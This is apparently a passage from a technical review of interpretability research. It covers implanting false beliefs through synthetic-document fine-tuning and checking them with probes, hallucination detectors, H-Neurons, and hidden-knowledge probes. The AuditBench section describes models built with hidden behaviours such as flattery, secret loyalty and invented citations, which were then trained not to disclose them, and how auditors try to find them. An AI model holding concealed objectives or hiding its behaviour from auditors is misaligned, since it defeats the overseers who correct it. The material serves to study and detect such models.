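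For the third measure, the researchers trained a truth probe on 200 ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted facts. A false fact passed if the probe classified it as true and the real fact as false. Facts implanted by document fine-tuning and by prompting usually passed, again except for the egregious ones. This counts against the probe as a measure of belief, because the prompted model had often abandoned the same kinds of fact under pressure. The hidden states may mark what is true according to the prompt, and a probe trained on ordinary statements can't separate that from what the model believes.

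In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they hadn't trained it on. They then trained a linear probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but it missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

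If an implanted fact passes this test, this kind of probe doesn't distinguish it from real knowledge, but a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents the fact as false. The implanted true facts should have kept the probe from just detecting synthetic documents. However, the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and part of the probe's direction seemed to track how normal a statement was.

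Researchers who implant a fact through document fine-tuning know exactly what they tried to teach the model, but they don't know whether the model believes it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers have to check an implanted belief with much the same methods as any other belief. In both cases, the model might be playing a role, or its answers might change with the context.

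### False facts in the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts and many documents about each. During training, each document followed a prompt that contained its fact between the tags, so the model learned to write as if the tagged fact were true.

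The belief rate is the share of responses that act on a tagged fact without mentioning, in either the answer or the written reasoning, that the fact came from the prompt. On simple questions about facts left out of training, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. When the original model went along with a tagged fact, it usually noted where the fact came from.

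On some indirect questions, the new model acted on facts absent from its training nearly as often as models fine-tuned separately on each fact. But it gave up a fact more often than those models did when a user asked whether it was sure and then cited authorities against it. The new model was also weak on facts from after the knowledge cutoff. These were the hardest for Slocum's strict probe to detect, but the new model tended to attribute them to the prompt because it had no other information about the events. A fact can therefore look like genuine knowledge on one measure but not on another.

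Sutradhar and Roger also examined the hidden states with the Jacobian lens, a method that translates a middle layer's hidden state into the words it makes more likely. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words were prominent when the original model processed a tagged falsehood, but in the newly trained model they were about as rare as for true facts. The words could have been prominent in the original model partly because it was processing answers written by the new model. But the researchers found a similar pattern in the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before any answer.

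This seems to conflict with Slocum's result that a standard probe usually classifies prompted falsehoods as true. The two studies used different models, prompts and statements, so they may not actually conflict. A model might also represent a claim as true for the current conversation and still have some tendency to call it false.

Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model further, rewarding it for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. The belief rate rose again, but they point out that this result is harder to trust. The reward was nearly the same as the measure of belief, so the model could have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more than before.

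### Models with a known hidden purpose

Researchers can implant a purpose or a habit in a model much as they implant a fact, then check whether someone else can find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues used synthetic documents to build a model for such a test. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and inventing citations.

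The researchers taught each behaviour to Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. The resulting models often disclosed the behaviour when asked about it, so the researchers also trained them not to, again in two ways. This produced four models for each behaviour, or 56 in total. In tests of their answers, all 56 showed the behaviour they were taught more strongly than the original Llama.

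The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each investigation, which succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each model and tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
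| Many generated prompts for the target to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't use the target's hidden states. Sparse autoencoders helped very little with any type of model, and steering towards honesty made the investigator perform worse. A verbaliser did better, beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. For models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, tools that read or changed hidden states raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. These tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations.

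The investigator didn't always guess correctly, even with a tool that gave good evidence. It sometimes barely used the tool, failed to separate useful results from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from the useful results. The success rate therefore depends on the investigator as well as on what the tool can find in the target.

The result also depends heavily on how the target learned its behaviour. When the target was given generated texts to continue, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. The improvement was much smaller for models that had learned from conversations. This makes sense because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour may continue a text by writing another such document. The investigator would then be finding a memory of the training data, which a model that developed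 a bad habit by itself might not have.

Without additional tools, the investigator missed a behaviour known to be there in almost two-thirds of runs, so a failed search is weak evidence that a model is free of hidden behaviours. We can't use these results to estimate how often an audit would raise a false alarm, because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

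Researchers can also find a behaviour without finding the purpose behind it. A model that flatters users might be pursuing their approval, or it might only have learned a flattering style. Both would count as flattery in AuditBench, but the two models could act differently when flattery would displease the user. To measure fidelity to a purpose, researchers would need test models that behave alike for different reasons, and situations in which those reasons lead them to act differently.

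## Which hallucinations show in the hidden states

Two false answers can look alike but have different causes. The imagined model from earlier gives Kraków as Joseph Conrad's birthplace because its weights link the two names. If it gives Warsaw as the birthplace of Ewa Mazur, the office clerk whom no one has written about, it is only guessing a large Polish city. Experiments suggest that hidden states often reveal this kind of guess, because a model processes unfamiliar names differently from familiar ones. Hidden states are much less likely to reveal the mistake about Conrad.

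### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to test whether a model's hidden states indicate which names it recognises. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They excluded the rest.

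They then compared how often each feature (a direction in the autoencoder's dictionary) was active at the last token of known and unknown names. The score was the difference between the two rates, so a feature active on 80% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.7. In the smaller model, the best feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and the song "Turquoise Submarine", and the best one for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine". Both features distinguished known from unknown names for all four types of name.

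Ferrando and colleagues changed these features in the chat version of the smaller model while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every question. Adding the known-name feature made refusals slightly rarer, and in one example the model invented facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. Altering the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction made refusals much rarer.

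Anthropic researchers traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, the model refuses by default, and features for known names suppress the refusal. This could explain some hallucinations. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-name features, and the model refused once the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough. The model apparently recognised Karpathy but couldn't recall one of his papers.

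The forum post gives a simpler example of a model recognizing an entity but getting a fact about it wrong. When asked in Arabic where the Eiffel Tower is, Gemma 2 2B confidently answers Dubai.

Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B, unlike some models, attempts an answer by default instead of refusing, and that its wrong answers look like ordinary attempts that lack the fact. The features that distinguished its refusals mostly represented polite, official or apologetic wording. This fits Kazei's other evidence that the model's refusal direction controls how an answer begins.

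### Whether models use these features

Ferrando and colleagues steered with a vector about twice as long as a typical hidden state, which could easily push the hidden states outside the model's normal range. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same two features at values that occur naturally.

They first confirmed the original effect. Strong steering with the unknown-name feature raised the share of questions that Gemma 2 2B declined from 33% to 79%. When they then set the feature to a value near the top of its natural range, only at the name's last token, the share rose by 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. An unnaturally high value at the same token raised it by 12 points.

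Che and Li also paired 148 questions about unknown names with similar questions about known ones. Gemma declined the questions about unknown names 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-name feature's value into the matching question about a known name reproduced 12% of this difference, or about 3.4 points. Copying the known-name feature's value reproduced 5%, and neither effect was clearly different from zero.

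Another test used two names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Gemma's answers were 11.2 points more accurate when the question used the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none of it.

The model's hidden states therefore carry information about the name that affects its answers, but these two features hold little of it. Che and Li got larger effects using a different direction. Like Lee and colleagues' mean shift, it is the difference between two averages, here for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying a state's position along this direction reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals. Removing the direction had little effect (7%), perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In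 Gemma, copying had a smaller effect (27%) than removal (61%).

A direction can detect an invented name perfectly without helping the model to refuse. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes one that separates real places from invented ones such as "Norlandia", but makes the words that begin a refusal less likely. Removing the direction barely changes the output, because a much larger part of the hidden state already pushes the model to repeat the start of the name.

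Refusal also depends on what the question asks about the unfamiliar name. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked models about invented subjects, covering 15 relations, or types of fact. For each relation, it measured how well a single linear function could turn a model's representation of any subject into its representation of the answer. The better the function worked, the more likely the models were to invent an answer. This may be because such a function gives a plausible output for any input, including a name the model has never encountered, but the experiments didn't test this explanation.

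### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

If hidden states mainly reflect whether a model recognises a name and recalls something about it, they should reveal guesses about unfamiliar people but not false memories about familiar ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested this directly in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

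The researchers gave two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 12,293 unfinished sentences about people, such as "The name of the father of [someone] is". Each sentence left out the person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. After grading the answers, the researchers sorted the false ones by how much each depended on the person's name.

The method relies on Geva and colleagues' earlier work on how models recall facts. Early layers add information about a person to the hidden states at the person's name. In the middle layers, attention (the step that mixes in information from earlier tokens) carries this information to the last token, and the upper layers select the answer. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed.

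Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)], where M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and H is uncertainty. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and 1 bit if P and Q don't overlap at all. Suppose the model gives "Kraków" 80% for Conrad and all other answers together 20%, and blocking swaps these figures. M is then 50% for each, and the divergence is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. If "Warsaw" for Ewa Mazur falls only from 40% to 30%, the divergence is 0.008 bits, because the model would have given much the same answer about anyone.

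Cheang and colleagues divided false answers into two kinds, using the average divergence for correct answers as the cutoff. False answers above the cutoff are associated hallucinations, which come from recalling a strong but wrong association with the subject, and those below it are unassociated hallucinations. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated.

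That percentage depends on the cutoff. Because the cutoff is an average, many correct answers must also fall below it. The unassociated group therefore probably includes some false answers that depend on the name about as much as many correct answers do.

The hidden states of associated hallucinations closely resembled those of correct answers. At layer 25 of LLaMA-3-8B, the last-token states within each of these two groups had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2. In both groups, the model had added different information for each person, which moved the states apart. The average similarity among unassociated hallucinations was about 0.5, because their states still mostly reflected the wording that the sentences shared.

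### Which errors detectors catch

Cheang and colleagues then trained separate detectors for the two kinds of hallucination, each on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden states at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
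| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Even the best detector did poorly on associated hallucinations. At a cutoff of 0.5, it caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers, compared with 87% and 7.5% for unassociated hallucinations. Mistral-7B had a similar gap, with last-token AUROCs of 0.92 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.63 for associated ones. Asking the same question five times and checking whether the answers agreed also worked less well on associated hallucinations, since a model that strongly associates the wrong answer with a name tends to repeat it. For LLaMA, that method's AUROC was 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 for associated ones.

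Page views detect unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the best probe does, without using the model's hidden states. Most of that probe's success could therefore come from recognising obscure people. Similarly, much of the success on ConfabQA came from recognising hard questions. For associated hallucinations, the probe's score is much lower, but its lead over page views is larger, at 0.21 compared with 0.06. Some of this lead may come from the type of question. Dates of birth might be easier than mothers' names, for example, and the comparison had no baseline for question type.

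Training the models to refuse gave a similar result. When Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. It declined only 28% of questions that had produced associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it evidently treated associated hallucinations much like correct answers. When trained instead to decline questions that had produced associated hallucinations, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

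The wrongly declined questions result from relying on familiarity. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which studies how strongly hidden states mark a name as familiar, warns that a system that abstains on unfamiliar names will abstain more on obscure subjects. Such a system will decline some questions that the model would have answered correctly.

### How much the labels build in

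Part of this result follows from how Cheang and colleagues labelled the answers. They sorted false answers by the effect of blocking attention to the name, so associated hallucinations were bound to depend on that attention. They acknowledge this but say two other tests support the same conclusion. Corrupting the hidden states at the name, or at the last token, also strongly affected correct answers and associated hallucinations but affected unassociated ones much less.

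These tests are less independent than the reply suggests. Information about the person reaches the last token mainly through the attention that the labelling procedure blocked. If blocking that attention changes an answer, corrupting the hidden states at the tokens naming the person or at the last token will usually change it too.

Evidence from outside this route is more convincing. The hidden states at the name were about as long, as vectors, for associated hallucinations as for correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations they were about 5% shorter in the middle layers. The three groups also differed in how well known their subjects were:

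| Popularity of the person | Correct | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third of the range | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest third of the range | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The labelling also doesn't guarantee that a detector will fail. It selects false answers that depend on the name, as correct answers do, but other signs that they are false may remain. If the hidden states had contained a clear sign that "Kraków" was the wrong birthplace, a probe trained on 1,000 associated hallucinations could have learned to detect it. The AUROC of 0.69 suggests that any such sign was weak in the states tested.

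The signal might be stronger elsewhere, because the best probe used only the last layer and the token just before the answer, and other researchers have found stronger signals in middle layers and at the answer itself. The study also covers only four types of fact about people, and both models are small and old by current standards.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) avoids the labelling problem by varying the strength of a misleading correlation in the training data from 0 to 0.9. As the correlation grew stronger, models refused fewer questions about people who were not in the training data, and hallucination detection methods became less reliable. This supports Cheang and colleagues' explanation but makes their distinction less clear. If the training data strongly linked Polish surnames with Warsaw, a model's answer of "Warsaw" for Ewa Mazur could depend heavily on her name, even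 though she was not in the data.

### What an average score hides

Researchers usually report one AUROC for all false answers together, and each kind of hallucination affects it in proportion to its share of the errors. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.9 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.6 on associated ones, and a share *a* of the errors is associated. Its overall AUROC is

(1 − a) × 0.9 + a × 0.6

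Associated errors make up 16% of LLaMA's errors overall, which gives an overall AUROC of 0.85. Among the most popular people, 14 of every 48 errors (29%) were associated, which would lower the overall AUROC to 0.81. Both scores look respectable, although the detector is only slightly better than guessing on associated errors.

A detector can have a higher overall AUROC and still be worse at detecting associated hallucinations. Suppose a second detector scores 0.95 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.5 on associated ones. On the set with 16% associated errors, its overall AUROC would be 0.88, so it would appear to beat the first detector even though it can't detect associated hallucinations at all.

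The share of associated errors also depends on what people ask and how the developer has trained the model. Cheang and colleagues point out that if users mostly ask about well-known subjects, associated hallucinations could make up a substantial part of the errors they see. Training a model to refuse could increase that share further. If LLaMA declined 82% of the questions behind its 7,381 unassociated hallucinations and 28% of those behind its 1,406 associated ones, about 1,330 unassociated and 1,010 associated hallucinations would remain. The associated ones would then be 43% of the errors, and the first detector's AUROC would fall to 0.77, assuming it does as well on the remaining errors as on the original ones. It would probably do worse, since the refusals would tend to remove the errors that are easiest to detect.

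Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two scores separately. Sorting the errors to do this requires access to the model's internals, but a researcher without that access could at least report results separately for popular and obscure subjects.

### H-Neurons

The detectors above use whole hidden states or summary measures. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a small number of individual neurons could also detect hallucinations. These neurons are in the part of each layer that processes each token's vector separately. Each neuron computes a number, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the layer's output. Gao and colleagues measured a neuron's contribution by dividing the length of the vector it adds by the length of the layer's whole output.

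To find neurons linked to hallucination, Gao and colleagues asked each model trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then trained a logistic regression on the neurons' contributions, with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and pushes most weights to exactly zero. They called the neurons that kept a positive weight H-Neurons. A larger contribution from one of these neurons raised the predicted probability of a hallucination. H-Neurons made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

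The table shows the percentage of single answers that classifiers labelled correctly using H-Neurons or the same number of random neurons. Guessing would label 50% correctly.

| Model | Trivia, random | Trivia, H-Neurons | Invented subjects, random | Invented subjects, H-Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 61.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 91.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 61.1 | 81.0 | 57.4 | 86.6 |
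| Gemma-3-4B | 62.0 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | 83.6 | 58.2 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1 | 70.1 | 50.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 96.7 |

H-Neurons clearly beat random neurons in most cases, although they did worse than guessing for Llama-3.1-8B on invented subjects. But random neurons beat guessing in every case, which means that many neurons must carry some of the signal. The high scores on invented subjects might come from the classifier distinguishing answers from refusals, since the right response to a question about something that doesn't exist is to say so.

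Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text in the prompt, give up correct answers when a user objected, and obey harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when that means being untruthful. The trend had exceptions. For instance, Gemma-3-4B gave in to objections more often as the factor first increased, then less often as it increased further. Gao and colleagues suspect that strong amplification pushed some models outside their normal range.

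The classifiers still detected hallucinations better than chance when applied to the base versions of the models, so the signal seems to exist before developers train a model to follow instructions.

### Re-examining the H-Neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated parts of this work on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They wanted to know whether the procedure finds the neurons responsible for hallucination or just one of many sets of neurons that help predict it.

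Hallucinations could still be detected from the hidden states. For Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC was 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on questions from web searches. Cavus and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, so these scores exclude questions it got right only some of the time.

They also report that the neurons affect the model's answers as a group, but the evidence for this is thin. Switching them off lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2% and MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both drops were statistically significant, but switching off random neurons from the same layers also lowered Gemma's accuracy, to 48.2%, and raised MedGemma's to 50.4%, a change twice as large as MedGemma's drop.

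Switching off "hallucination neurons" made the models less accurate. This could still fit Gao and colleagues' account, because a less compliant model might guess less often and lose the guesses that happened to be right. But doubling the neurons' activations lowered accuracy too, and Cavus and colleagues didn't check whether the changes harmed the models' general abilities.

The claim that the method had located particular neurons did not hold up. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method hadn't selected. An L1 penalty is known to choose unreliably between correlated neurons. Suppose two neurons always have equal values, and the classifier needs their weights to add up to 2. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty of 2, so tiny differences in the data decide which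 neuron gets the weight. An L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights, is 4 for the uneven choices and 2 for the even one, so it favours sharing the weight.

The other checks were consistent with this weakness. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on random resamples of the data, two selections typically shared between 45% and 69% of their combined neurons. At most a quarter of the selected neurons were also among the top choices under an L2 penalty. Four neurons were selected for both trivia and biomedical questions, far more than expected by chance, but none appeared in all three selections.

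The classifiers transferred better than the lists of neurons did. One trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions, and all six transfers between datasets beat chance. This includes the transfers between the biomedical and web-search classifiers, which had no neurons in common. The signal therefore seems to be spread over many correlated neurons, of which each classifier uses a small sample.

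Neither team sorted the false answers into associated and unassociated ones, so it isn't clear whether these neurons help detect the errors that Cheang and colleagues' detectors missed. Repeating the attention-blocking test on the trivia errors would settle this. If the classifiers did well only on the unassociated errors, the neurons would probably reflect whether the model recalls anything about the subject, as most signals in whole hidden states seem to.

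## When the hidden state is right and the answer is wrong

The false answers in the last section came from recalling the wrong thing or nothing at all. A model can also answer "Kraków" when asked where Joseph Conrad was born, even though a probe on its hidden states correctly picks "Berdychiv". The model may have known the answer and failed to give it, as researchers often conclude, but a probe can also succeed for other reasons, and studies differ in how many of these they rule out.

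### Sorting the disagreements

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) compares two ways of getting an answer from GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early language models. One is to read the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, and the other is to train a linear probe on the model's last hidden state to judge whether an answer is correct. In the paper's illustration, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 70%, while the probe gives "yes" a 10% chance of being correct.

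Some researchers had likened such disagreements to lying. Liu and colleagues separated three kinds:

- The model's output is confidently wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- Both are confident, and only the probe is right. The paper labels this "deception", in quotation marks because it makes no claim about the model's intentions.
- The probe does better on some questions and the output on others.

The table gives the accuracy of each method for GPT-J, in per cent. Every question had two possible answers.

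| Dataset | Output | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions from web searches) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Most disagreements were of the first or third kind. Only CREAK produced many of the "deception" kind, and on CREAK the model's outputs were no more accurate than guessing. The prompt may have failed to get the model to do the task. Liu and colleagues used one prompt for each experiment and think a better one probably exists, especially for CREAK.

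Averaging helps because of the third kind of disagreement. Suppose the probe gives the right answer a probability of 45% on one question and 90% on another, while the output gives it 90% and 30%. Each method gets one question wrong, but their equal-weight average gets both right, with 67.5% on the first and 60% on the second. The output must therefore draw on some information that the linear probe misses.

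The probe also has an advantage in this comparison because it learned from many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs were 6.9% more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK, though the probe was still 1.7% more accurate on BoolQ.

### The tokens that state the answer

How well a probe detects errors depends heavily on which token it reads. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 or 8 billion weights give free-form answers to questions. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. They call such tokens the exact answer tokens. The table gives AUROCs for detecting Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors. The pronoun task requires working out whom "he" or "she"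 refers to.

| Signal | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the exact answer | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token generated | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A researcher who read only the last token would badly underestimate the information in the hidden states. But on trivia, the probe outperformed the output probability only in models trained to follow instructions. In base Mistral-7B, the lowest token probability had an AUROC of 0.85 and the probe 0.84, and in base Llama 3 8B both had 0.82. Instruction training may make a model's probabilities a worse guide to its factual errors. On pronouns and mathematics, the probe was well ahead in the base models too.

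The probes transferred poorly between tasks that needed different skills. Orgad and colleagues trained and tested them on every pairing of ten datasets, and most scores were above 0.5. But a probe rarely beat the output scores on a dataset it wasn't trained on, unless the two datasets needed similar skills, as two sets of factual questions do. The scoring was also generous, because it counted a probe as successful even if it reliably ranked answers the wrong way round.

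The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. A probe could predict which questions would get more than ten different answers, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models. It was much worse at identifying questions to which the model kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). Cheang and colleagues had similar trouble detecting associated hallucinations, which also tend to recur when the question is repeated.

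Orgad and colleagues then used the error probe to choose one of the 30 answers. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried, and by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of question, including those where the model mostly gave one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. Gains that large are partly due to how the researchers grouped the questions. If at least half of the answers are the same wrong answer, a majority vote is certain to fail, so the probe can only improve on it. Still, the probe often found the right answer among many wrong ones to the same question, which it couldn't have done if it detected only whether a question was hard.

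### A definition of knowing

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this kind of choice into a definition. They take a question, a set of right answers (including different wordings) and a set of plausible wrong ones, and give every answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that way of scoring, is

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

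K is the AUROC within a single question, except that ties count as failures. If K is 1, the model has perfect knowledge of the fact. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities.

One question in the study was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows three ways of scoring the candidate answers with Gemma 2 9B. "Judged true" is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

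| Answer | Right | Probability of generating it | Judged true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

By this definition the model knows the answer perfectly, because the probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones. But a model can meet this definition even when the probe's scores show a lot of uncertainty. Here, the probe gives every answer less than a 50% chance of being correct and scores "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group". With the usual cutoff, a hallucination detector built on this probe would flag all six answers.

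Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it was missing. On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama did well when asked to judge an answer.

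For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe may have got some of these right by favouring neatly formed names, since the right answers in its training data all matched the dataset's wording exactly. This probably isn't the main explanation, because 1,000 samples should include many neatly formed wrong names. Adding wrong answers from the same dataset would help test this.

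The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 samples raised this only slightly, to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the missing right answers had been added to the samples.

### Correcting missed medical hazards

If a model's hidden states contain the right answer, changing them might make the model give that answer. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical triage in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave two models 400 short patient cases. Doctors had classified 144 of the cases as hazards needing action and 256 as benign. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards, and Steerling-8B, which has a built-in layer of named medical concepts, detected 51.

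A linear probe on Qwen's hidden states separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the model's 45% detection rate from that score and report a 53-percentage-point gap between knowledge and action. The subtraction isn't meaningful, because a detection rate depends on the chosen cutoff, while AUROC is computed across all cutoffs.

They then tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards. The table shows the best result for each, and for changes to random concepts. The Steerling figures cover only cases written by a doctor.

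| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing random concepts (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising sparse autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a direction at layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a direction at layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The strongest steering corrected only 24% of the missed hazards. The concept changes seem to have worked by disturbing the model at random, since the best setting switched the hazard concepts off. The last two methods are nearly the same. Both add the average difference between the hidden states of detected and missed hazards, but at neighbouring layers and different strengths. Basu and colleagues calculated these differences from the same cases they then tried to correct, so the method might do worse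 on new ones.

The grading method makes the result harder to interpret. A program looked for phrases such as "contact your provider" and missed equivalent ones such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, leaving 39 missed hazards instead of 79. About half of the original misses were apparently correct answers whose wording the first program didn't recognize. Steering could have "corrected" some of them just by changing the wording.

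The probe's score may also overstate how well Qwen's hidden states represented the hazards. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from the 200 cases written by a doctor, and only 12 from the 200 real patient messages. A rule that flagged every doctor-written case and no real message would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already scored 0.96 at the first layer, so much of its success could come from vocabulary and style.

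### Recognising unanswerable questions

A study of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, posted on a forum, found a similar gap with questions that have no knowable answer, such as predictions and matters of opinion. A probe at the end of the question separated 1,031 of these from 2,338 answerable ones with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of its accuracy on the two groups). The model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

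The model also abstained on 27% of the answerable questions. Its abstentions evidently didn't depend on the kind of answerability that the probe detected. Among the unanswerable questions, the ones it answered were, on average, slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end of the probe's scale than the ones it declined.

The answerable questions came from trivia collections and similar tests, while the dataset's compilers gathered the others specifically because they were unanswerable. A classifier given only the text might separate the two groups almost as well as the probe, but the study did not include this baseline. Also, not every answer to an unanswerable question is a hallucination, since a model can reasonably discuss a matter of opinion. The study therefore gives good evidence that the probe's classifications and the model's abstentions differ, but weaker evidence that the model's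 hidden state represented that it should abstain.

### From decodable to known

There are three main ways in which a probe could find the right answer without the model knowing it.

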